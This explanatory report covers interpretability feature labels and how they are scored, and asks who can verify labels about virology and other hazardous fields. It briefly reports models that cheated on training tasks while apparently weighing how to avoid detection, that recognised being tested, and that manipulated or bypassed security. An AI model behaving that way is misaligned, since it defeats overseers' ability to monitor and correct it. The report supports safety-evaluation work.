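# Who can verify interpretations of AI model internals in virology and other specialist fields

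## Features, labels and the need for subject knowledge

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Much of this work produces labels, which are short descriptions, in ordinary words, of what an internal signal responds to or does. Language models now write most of these labels because there are far too many signals for people to describe. Anyone can check a label about the names of months, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether a label about virology, chemistry or computer intrusion is right. Developers and governments badly want to know what models can do in these specialist fields.

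### From text to label

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the list holds 5,120 numbers at each of 64 layers. A single number usually means little, because it rises and falls in unrelated contexts.

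Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that they treat as each representing one thing. In a simple example from *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's set of free interpretability tools, the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words related to cats.

The usual way to find features is to train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a list of activations as a few active features out of many thousands, then tries to rebuild the original list from those few. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps as

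$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt copy. The middle term $f(x)$ is a much longer list with one entry per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all the entries to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction for one feature. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible and penalises the use of many features at once. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for Qwen3.5-27B that turn the 5,120 numbers in $x$ into 50 or 100 active features out of about 80,000.

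That procedure rewards accurate copies made from few parts. It doesn't require each part to stand for one thing that a person would recognise, such as cats, so any such label is a guess that someone has to test. Researchers still disagree about how often the guess is right. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to draw conclusions about how well the method works.

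Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, give an example that needs no special knowledge. They ran ten million tokens of web text through a small model from Meta and kept the passages in which each feature was strongly active. One feature, labelled "Olympics", was active on the words "Olympic", "Olympics" and "Olympian". When they set this feature to a high value while the model answered questions, the answers turned to the Olympics whatever the question.

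That last step, called steering, means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs to see how its output changes. Researchers usually add a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h$, so $h' = h + \alpha d$, with $\alpha$ positive to strengthen the feature and negative to suppress it. When a Qwen model mixed stray Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the Qwen Team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. Steering provides information that reading examples cannot, because what activates a feature may differ from what the feature does to the output.

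Machines write the labels because there are too many features for people to label by hand. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 256,000 features on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and with a million on four chosen layers of each. Qwen3.5-27B has about five million features in total, with 80,000 on each of 64 layers. At a minute per feature, one person working full time would need more than forty years to label them all.

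Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give the job to another language model, a machine labeller. It receives forty short excerpts in which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a brief description of the pattern. Another model then scores the description. The labelling costs about $200 per million features, so the machine labeller could do the forty years of work for roughly $1,000.

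In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a newer method that does not use features. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. Invented details about the text given to the model being studied are easy to catch by checking that text, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. Users of this method still need to know the subject, even though they don't have to interpret features.

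### Where a lay reader's check runs out

Any reader of English can judge some feature labels. Paulo and colleagues discuss one feature that is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". Its machine-generated label covers prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A lay reader can see that the part about returning is right, but that the label is a little off because "return" in the third phrase is a noun.

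Month names are easier still. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, picked out 77 features in the model Mistral-7B for their responses to month names. Because one idea is spread over so many features, a label on any one of them may describe only part of it. But a lay reader could still check the examples for any of the 77 to see whether it responds to every month, to a few, or to "march" and "may" as verbs.

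A feature's label might name a class of virus, and its examples might be sentences from research papers. The feature may track that class, or it may track something similar, such as a related class that the same papers discuss or an unrelated term with similar spelling. Or it may track only the papers' vocabulary and activate on anything written in that style. A lay reader cannot tell these possibilities apart, because each would produce examples full of the same unfamiliar words.

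The vocabulary problem is common in at least one area outside virology. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected "reasoning" features in the usual way, by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that does not. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features became active. Many were responding to cue words such as "wait". The remaining features failed when tested against counterexamples that a language model wrote, and none in the 22 set-ups met the full definition of a reasoning feature. Steering might not have exposed the mistake, since strengthening a "wait" feature can make a model write "wait" more often, which may look like more reasoning.

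Ma and colleagues could run this test because anyone can recognise a passage with no reasoning in it. An equivalent test for a class of virus requires someone who knows enough virology to recognise passages that discuss the class without using its usual words, and passages that use those words but are about something else.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. One feature is labelled "Infectious Mononucleosis" and has a perfect automated score. Both of its printed examples contain the word "mononucleosis", so they alone cannot show whether the feature responds to the disease or just the word. One example also mentions the Paul Bunnell test, and the other mentions heterophile antibodies. A doctor knows that the test looks for those antibodies, and could check whether the feature stays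 active in a passage that mentions them without naming the disease.

Another feature in the same table is labeled "Lapse Feature" and scores 0.97 out of 1. Its examples are about prolapse, in which an organ slips out of place. The feature may respond to the condition or only to the letters "lapse" in the word, and the score doesn't show which. Someone who saw the label without the examples probably wouldn't expect either.

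Some labels are false in ways that a lay reader would miss. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain with two distinct ends, the N-terminus and the C-terminus. The label attributes a feature to a pattern at the C-terminus, but the feature is also present at the N-terminus. A biologist with the data could reject this label.

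Specialists can do this work. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and in the other three they failed to predict activity that occurred. However, the 30 features came from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so the result probably overstates how accurate medical labels are in general.

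### Hazard assessments

A wrong label about months does little damage, but errors matter more when a label is used as evidence in a hazard assessment. Such an assessment judges how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, and it can determine which protections a developer applies. Anthropic reserves its AI Safety Level 3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In 2025 it applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule that risk out.

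Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the evidence behind such decisions in biology at eight AI companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The evidence also included uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with the internet alone. Four of the companies had published no biological tests at all. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but could not rule this out.

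A dangerous-capability audit is an examination, by the developer or an outsider, of the evidence behind a hazard assessment. Ho and Berg would trust outsiders' tests more, since a company has an incentive to look less hard. The outsiders they name are the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the non-profit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation.

These assessments concentrate on biology, chemistry and cyber because a few people with the right knowledge could do great harm in these fields, and text or code can convey much of that knowledge. Biology usually comes first, since a pathogen can keep spreading after release. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report on a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon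 or will do so within two to three years. The respondents worried more about pandemics than chemical attacks. Cyber is included for a different reason, which is that a model that can run code can attempt an intrusion itself, without a laboratory.

Most of the evidence in a hazard assessment concerns behaviour, such as the questions a model answered or the tasks it finished. That behaviour can mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. Using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of such awareness on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding test, against less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. If that carries over to virology questions, a low score is less reassuring than it seems, and an assessor has reason to look at the model's internals. But the labels on internal features can mislead too. A feature that tracks vocabulary but is labelled as a virus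 class could make a model look more dangerous than it is, while a feature that tracks something hazardous could go unnoticed because its label is bland.

### Knowing the subject and having permission

Two kinds of expertise are relevant to such a label. A specialist, such as a virologist, is trained in the label's subject. An interpretability researcher is trained in studying model internals and may know nothing about viruses. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from a feature's strongest examples tend to be too narrow, so a virologist who saw only those examples might approve a label that fails on the rest. The interpretability researcher knows about this problem but might be unable to say whether two sentences are about the same virus, even after seeing all the examples.

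Subject expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in complex laboratory work. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own sub-areas. This suggests that "a virologist" may be too loose a description of the person needed to check a particular label. SecureBio made the questions hard on purpose, so the figure doesn't measure virologists' general competence.

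Reviewers need permission as well as competence, because some of what they would need to read is risky to spread. A cleared person holds a government security clearance, which allows access to classified information up to some level. A vetted person has passed a check by a company or its vendor before getting access to something the company restricts. Anthropic was referring to vetting when it wrote, in a threat assessment that Bettelheim and Owens quote, that safeguarding sensitive biological content will require signals "to verify user legitimacy". A vetted virologist still needs a clearance to read classified material, while a cleared official is not automatically entitled to use a company's restricted model and may know no virology.

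Checking a specialist label therefore takes several steps, in rough order. Someone first has to separate the claims that need a specialist from those that an interpretability researcher can settle. The next step is to examine how the machine labeller arrived at the label, how the label scored, and whether language models agree with specialists closely enough to stand in for them. Databases, experiments and running code can settle some of the remaining claims. People have to judge the rest, and before they can review a dangerous-capability finding, someone has to find them, vet them and decide how much they may see.

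## Deciding which claims in an interpretation need a specialist

Suppose a machine labeller labels a feature "pin-tumbler locks", the common kind on front doors, and someone uses the label as evidence that a model could help burglars. That argument depends on four separate claims. The input claim is that the feature is active on passages about these locks and inactive on other passages. The output claim is that the feature changes what the model writes, for instance by making its answers about locks more detailed. The subject claim is that the passages' common subject is pin-tumbler locks rather than the similar wafer locks on many desk drawers. The harm claim is that a burglar could make real use of whatever the feature tracks.

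| Claim | What would test it | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Recording the feature's activity on many passages, including some that ought to fool it | An interpretability researcher with access to the model's activations |
| Output | Steering the feature and comparing the model's answers | An interpretability researcher with the same access |
| Subject | Comparing the passages with what the field knows | A specialist, here a locksmith |
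| Harm | Comparing the subject matter with what people who do harm need and lack | Someone who knows both the field and its misuse, here a burglary investigator who understands locks |

A label is usually a short phrase, so the reader has to supply most of these claims. An assessor who sees "pin-tumbler locks" on a list of features may assume all four without noticing. If the label came from a machine labeller that was given only examples, there was evidence for the input claim at most.

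The division of labour in the table is approximate. An interpretability researcher can measure a feature's activity on any passage, but may need the locksmith to write the passages about wafer locks that would expose a mistake. The researcher can also steer the feature alone, but may be unable to tell whether the new answers about locks are better than the old ones.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

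A feature can pass a strict test of the input claim and still fail on the output claim. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that correspond to the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. For each trait they built 500 pairs of short texts, with both texts in a pair describing the same situation. In one pair, for example, a boss is counting on someone to finish a project by the end of the day. The person carefully organises the work in one text and procrastinates in the other.

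They then compared how often each feature was active on the two sides:

$$\Delta f_i = \left| P(f_{i,pos} > 0) - P(f_{i,neg} > 0) \right|$$

The first term is the share of high-trait texts in which feature $i$ is active, and the second is the same share for low-trait texts. A feature that responds to bosses or deadlines will be active about equally often in both sets, so its difference will be close to zero. Features that respond to the trait should have a large difference.

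One feature for conscientiousness did very well on this test. It was active in 88.4 percent of the conscientious texts and 9.6 percent of the others, and its average activation was almost fourteen times as high in the conscientious ones. But steering it barely changed the output. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength from −5 to +5, where 1 is the feature's highest activation in its training data, and at every setting they reported, the model answered that it would stay calm and focused and deal with the situation sensibly. They concluded that the feature was largely irrelevant to the output.

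The unsteered answer was already conscientious, so steering at +5 had little room to improve it. If the feature controlled conscientiousness, steering at −5 should have made the answer more careless, but it didn't. The published example covers one situation, so the feature could still matter in others.

An extraversion feature from the same study had a smaller gap. It was active in 93.4 percent of the extraverted texts and 25.8 percent of the others. Steering it clearly changed the answers, from kind and respectful at −5 to energetic and enthusiastic at +5. An openness feature had the widest gap of the three, at 97.6 percent against 18.2 percent, but steering it only made the answers slightly richer. In these three examples, the size of the gap didn't predict the size of the effect, though three hand-picked examples can't show how common such mismatches are.

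*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of labeling thousands of features in several models. The usual machine-written labels are based on the passages that activate a feature, while the two output-centric kinds are based on the feature's apparent effect on the model's output.

For one kind of output-centric label, they take the feature's direction $v_f$ and apply the step that a model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

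$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The highest entries in $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature most directly promotes. Finding these tokens takes a single matrix multiplication and no example passages. In the other method, researchers strengthen the feature while the model processes random prompts, and record which tokens' scores change most. This is slower, but it measures the change in the model's output instead of only predicting it.

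To test the output claim, the researchers strengthen the labeled feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeat this with each of two random features. A second language model receives the label and the three sets of text, and tries to pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2, the second model chose correctly about 49 percent of the time with labels based on activating passages, and about 55 and 57 percent of the time with labels from the two output-centric methods.

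On the test of the input claim, labels from activating passages usually did better than output-centric labels. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. So the usual labels, which come from activating passages, contain some information about a feature's effect, but much less than a reader might assume. The output-centric labels are also far from reliable.

In one of their examples, a feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promoted words about war. Together, these suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only the inputs or only the outputs would mention just business or just war, and either could badly mislead an assessor searching the labels for military subjects.

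A feature may need one subject term for what activates it and another for what it promotes. If a specialist such as a virologist sees only the activating passages, their approval covers only the first term.

Zhang and colleagues needed subject knowledge at the start and end of their experiment. Before they generated the paired texts, three experts decided which aspect of personality each situation would bring out. After the measurements, psychologists audited a language model's judgements about which features had shifted the answers. The measurements themselves required only people who knew how to use the tools.

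### When the subject is right and the harm is unclear

A specialist who confirms the subject term may still not know whether the subject is relevant to harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers, or services acting for them, used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. All the users had bypassed the company's regional restrictions. Their stated scientific purpose was often plausible and sometimes plainly medical. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work that could serve good or bad ends.

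In one case, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for a project whose stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content, did not block it. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen what the project proposed to remove. Two other cases involved toxin research with largely therapeutic aims. The classifiers let most of that work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in these two cases for breaking its regional rules, which did not require deciding what the research was for.

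Many of the investigators' concerns lay outside the science. One application appeared to come from civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Some users disguised their location, and one asked Claude to keep descriptions of the materials vague in progress reports. A virologist who saw only the technical passages would miss most of this. A feature's activations contain no information beyond what is in the text, so if a vaccine developer and a weapons developer submitted identical text to the same model, every feature would have the same values for both.

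Even people who do the research may not know what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. They could have judged a subject claim about their own experiments, but many would have got the harm claim wrong.

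Knowing who the users are isn't enough to judge their research either. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved.

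Assessing a harm claim about a feature is a little different from judging a user, because a feature has no intent to discover. The assessor has to ask how much the knowledge it represents would help someone who wanted to cause harm. That depends on which steps such people find difficult and what they could already learn elsewhere, which a virologist may not know. A virologist may correctly confirm that a feature tracks a class of virus, while someone with experience of weapons programmes considers that knowledge too basic to matter.

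### Where developers use internals now

Anthropic describes how it tested each major model in a long document called a system card. The clearest uses of internals in this testing come from alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its alignment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

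Anthropic treats these descriptions as leads. Its researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions, and they try to confirm a finding by another method before they fully trust it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) checks its findings about Opus 4.6 with other interpretability techniques and with altered prompts. These checks matter because the training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be accurately reconstructed, and does not directly reward them for being true.

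Anthropic also measured how much natural language autoencoders help an investigator. It trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and then asked an automated auditor to work out the motivation. Without access to the training data, the auditor still usually failed, but it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them.

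The system card for Mythos Preview also used features from sparse autoencoders. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent guide to the card, section 4.5.2 describes an automated search of the model's training records for those in which a feature's activation was in the top one percent. The search found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. Section 4.5.3 describes an investigation that linked positive emotions inside the model to less deliberation and more destructive actions.

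One feature in that search had the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. That observation supports an input claim, but it doesn't establish that "guilt" is the right term, because a feature that tracked only the vocabulary of dishonesty would be active on the same words. Psychologists would be better placed than biologists to design a test of whether the feature tracks guilt or only that vocabulary.

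None of these findings concerns chemistry or biology, so none depends on a chemical or biological feature label. Anthropic's published reasoning about biological risk relies on other evidence. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic says that tests of older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its tests of newer models no longer provide that assurance, so it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biology. To estimate how much Claude had helped one researcher, investigators read the exchanges in detail and judged that the help was mainly clerical. They compared that help with what they knew of the models' abilities and did not cite any features.

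A false label about a virus would therefore not have affected these judgements. The case for having specialists check labels rests mostly on how developers may use them in future, and Anthropic is already using model internals more in its safety work.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly pursued a full understanding of how models work, now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Lindsey cites section 6.6.4.10 of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that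 of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic already monitors deployed models with systems built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Anyone who reads an alert about a virology conversation will need to know virology, just as anyone who checks a feature label needs to know its subject.

### What presence and absence can show

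A correctly labelled feature for a dangerous subject does not show that the model can do anything dangerous. The conscientiousness feature, for example, was active in the right places but had almost no visible influence. A feature may also only help the model recognise a subject, which it must do to refuse requests about it. A model that refuses every question about lock-picking probably has some internal signal for lock-picking.

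Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found signals of this kind in individual neurons, the units that make up a network. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a neuron could be useful in a filter, but finding one doesn't show that the model could do what the text describes.

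Successful steering isn't enough to establish what a model can do either. Strengthening the "Olympics" feature made a model mention the Olympics in every answer, but didn't show how much the model knew about them. To learn whether a model can complete a difficult task, an assessor has to give it that task, or a similar one, and have a competent person mark the result.

The absence of a feature is also weak evidence. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their collection of text activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled supposedly dead features in Gemma 2 using the tokens they promote, then used those labels to find inputs that activated some of them. Earlier searches had missed these features because they lacked the right text. This could easily happen in a specialist field, since a general collection of web pages may contain very few passages on a narrow technical subject.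 Knowledge may also be spread over many features, as with the 77 that responded to month names in Mistral-7B, in which case any single label may not mention the subject clearly.

There is direct evidence that hazardous knowledge can remain in a model that appears to have lost it. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which trains a model to forget a body of text. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. They compared each neuron in the altered models with the same neuron in the original, and looked at how each method had lowered the model's score on a set of test questions. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

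An assessor who relied only on the test scores would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. In this case the internals gave a reason to distrust a reassuring result, which may be the most useful thing they can currently add to a hazard assessment. The assessor would still need further tests to find out whether anyone could recover the knowledge, and a specialist to judge how much it would help someone who did.

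## How machine-written labels are made and scored

Two systems dominate the automatic labelling of features, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI built one in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and then predict from each description how active the neuron would be on every token. The other is Delphi, an open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released with their machine labeller. Delphi gives the scoring model simpler questions and uses freely available models, which cuts the cost about 150-fold.

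### Writing the label

Delphi first runs text through the model and its autoencoder and records where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text, and about 15 percent of the features in one large autoencoder for Gemma 2 were never active on it. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only about 1 percent were never active, so which features get a label depends partly on the choice of text.

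The machine labeller receives forty excerpts of 32 tokens each, with numbers showing how strongly the feature is active on each marked token. Its instructions include sample answers, one of which gives the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" for the marked words "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The labeller receives only passages in which the feature is active, so it cannot check its guess against passages in which the feature is inactive.

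The label also depends on which forty excerpts the labeller is given. When it was shown only the strongest examples of one feature, the labeller wrote that the feature represents a buffer, something that separates or protects, in settings that include chemical reactions. It added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy when the examples covered every strength. The wider label had a detection score of 0.93, against 0.74 for the narrower one. A chemist who saw only the strongest examples might well have approved the narrower label.

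A wide sample can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the wide sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance, while the strongest examples led to a sensible label that scored 0.89.

### Detection and fuzzing

Delphi's two main tests treat a label as a rule for sorting passages. In detection, a language model reads the label and five passages, and says for each passage whether it fits the label. Paulo and colleagues typically use 100 passages in which the feature is active, spread evenly over ten levels of strength, and 100 in which it is inactive. The score is the share of correct answers, which for equal numbers of the two kinds is

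$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5. A label that fits only 60 of the 100 active passages, and none of the inactive ones, gets 0.80.

The scoring model has to decide how strictly to read a label. One example in its instructions uses the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer counts a passage about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard as matches, but not one about a defensive end. Under a strict reading, only the first passage would match, while under a loose reading all three would.

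Fuzzing tests individual words. The scoring model is given passages with some words highlighted, either those on which the feature was active or others chosen at random, and predicts whether the highlighting fits the label. A label can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. One label, for verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could match a highlighted "is" to the label, but verbs like "is" occur in most passages, so the label was useless for identifying the passages in which the feature was active.

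Paulo and colleagues' labels had median scores of about 0.75 on both tests, against 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 labels described passages from the features' data. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. The scores therefore track human opinion to some extent, but the raters were judging whether a label matched the text, so those who didn't know a subject could have approved the same wrong term as the model.

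A high score is also weak evidence that the feature is a real part of the model, because a label can accurately predict when a signal is active even if the signal's direction is arbitrary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the features' directions or their patterns of activity were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. Paulo and colleagues had found a much larger gap, with a median detection score of only 0.54 for a completely untrained autoencoder. The gap was probably smaller in the later work because its random versions still learned something from the data.

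### Passages that almost match

Standard detection draws its inactive passages at random, so labels that are too broad can still score well. Most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of the text, so a random passage usually has nothing in common with the active ones. If a feature responds only to pin-tumbler locks, the labels "pin-tumbler locks" and "locks" would probably get the same score, because few random web passages mention any lock. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking harder inactive passages from similar features. *DECODE* (2026), which analyses labels for a Gemma model, reports that random inactive passages are still in use.

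In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) looked for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but do not activate it themselves. These were better at falsifying labels and revealed biases in existing methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad. Ma and colleagues used counterexamples for a similar purpose in 2026, when they tested supposed "reasoning" features.

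*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several safeguards in testing its labels. It uses one set of articles to write the labels and another to test them. For each feature, the test includes up to 50 random passages where the feature is inactive and up to 50 harder ones where it is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Two models from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral, each write labels and test the other's.

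People can take the same kind of test. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a label and two similar texts, then chose the text that activated the feature. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Good labels evidently help people tell similar texts apart, although the annotators still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

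*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) replaces the single score with four. Clarity measures whether new passages written from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether existing passages that contain the labelled concept activate the feature more than passages that don't. Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations are limited to that concept. Faithfulness measures whether steering the feature makes the model write about the concept.

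One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label scored well on responsiveness and purity but poorly on clarity, because passages written about belts did not reliably activate the feature. Puri and colleagues also looked at the 10 percent of labels for a Llama model that scored highest on an OpenAI-style test. These labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

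FADE still depends on a language model to decide whether a passage contains the concept. To see how small this model could be, Puri and colleagues compared several with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o had marked as lacking the concept, but on only 45 percent of those marked as partly containing it. Because GPT-4o's answers were the standard, the comparison could not show where GPT-4o was wrong about a subject.

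### Fifty labels read by hand

In a project for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring scheme, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's labels for the first 50 features from one layer of a Gemma Scope autoencoder. They wrote their own label for each feature and checked whether Delphi's met five criteria. A label had to cover most of the feature's activations, hold up against attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect the feature had on the output, and fit into one or two short sentences.

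Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the text that activates a feature when they should have described what the model will write next. Three were too long or unclear. One used 89 words to list days and times, where the human label was "temporal information in formal event announcements". Two were factually wrong. For example, Delphi labelled a feature "short substrings" when it responds to tokens that end in "u".

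Only 4 percent of the labels were literally false, although 38 percent failed. The seven labels that failed because they missed a feature's role in the output could also mislead an assessor. The sample is small and comes from one layer of a small model, and the people who set the criteria also judged the labels. The published examples involve ordinary patterns such as spelling, grammar and dates, so a lay reader with enough examples could catch the mistakes.

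Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that can use tools, to fix these failures. The agent could look at weaker activations, write passages to test its guesses, steer the feature and revise the label. For one feature, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" alone did not activate the feature, which responded to recorded evidence. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, while Paulo and colleagues' labels cost about a fiftieth of a cent each.

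Finally, they compared Delphi and the agent with human experts in interpretability, who could test prompts and steer features. All three labelled the same 27 features:

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The summary at the top of Parkhamchuk and Payne's post gives a detection score for the humans (58 percent) but averages over all three tests for the agent (82 percent) and Delphi (84 percent). The humans were 16 points behind Delphi on the three-test average and 27 points behind on detection alone.

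The embedding column helps explain the gap. In that test, a small model converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers and checks whether the active passages are closer to the label than the inactive ones. Human and machine labels scored nearly the same on this test, which doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule. The human labels seem to have been about as close to the right topic as Delphi's, and to have lost points mainly when a language model had to use them to sort passages or words.

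### Why careful labels scored worse

The human researchers tried to describe all of a feature's activations. A feature's strongest examples often look consistent, but Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker activations make up more than 98 percent of the total and are much noisier. A label that covers the weaker activations needs qualifications, which the scoring model handled badly.

Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and that label scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human label for the same feature, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. The scoring model probably misapplied the human label, since it explicitly mentions "so far" and should have matched every passage that Delphi's label did. Another human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 percent, well below chance, although it had been accurate in manual tests. A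 third human label correctly described a feature as predicting a next token related to applications. It scored 55 percent, while Delphi's label for that feature, which described the input text, scored 85.5 percent.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest a second reason, that many features may have no clean description. Features mostly active on a single token scored 91.6 percent with the best method for each, while those spread thinly over many tokens scored 76.7 percent. They call this weak evidence that the autoencoder limits the scores more than the labeller does. The two explanations can both be true, but the labels that scored badly despite being accurate in manual tests point to a fault in the scoring.

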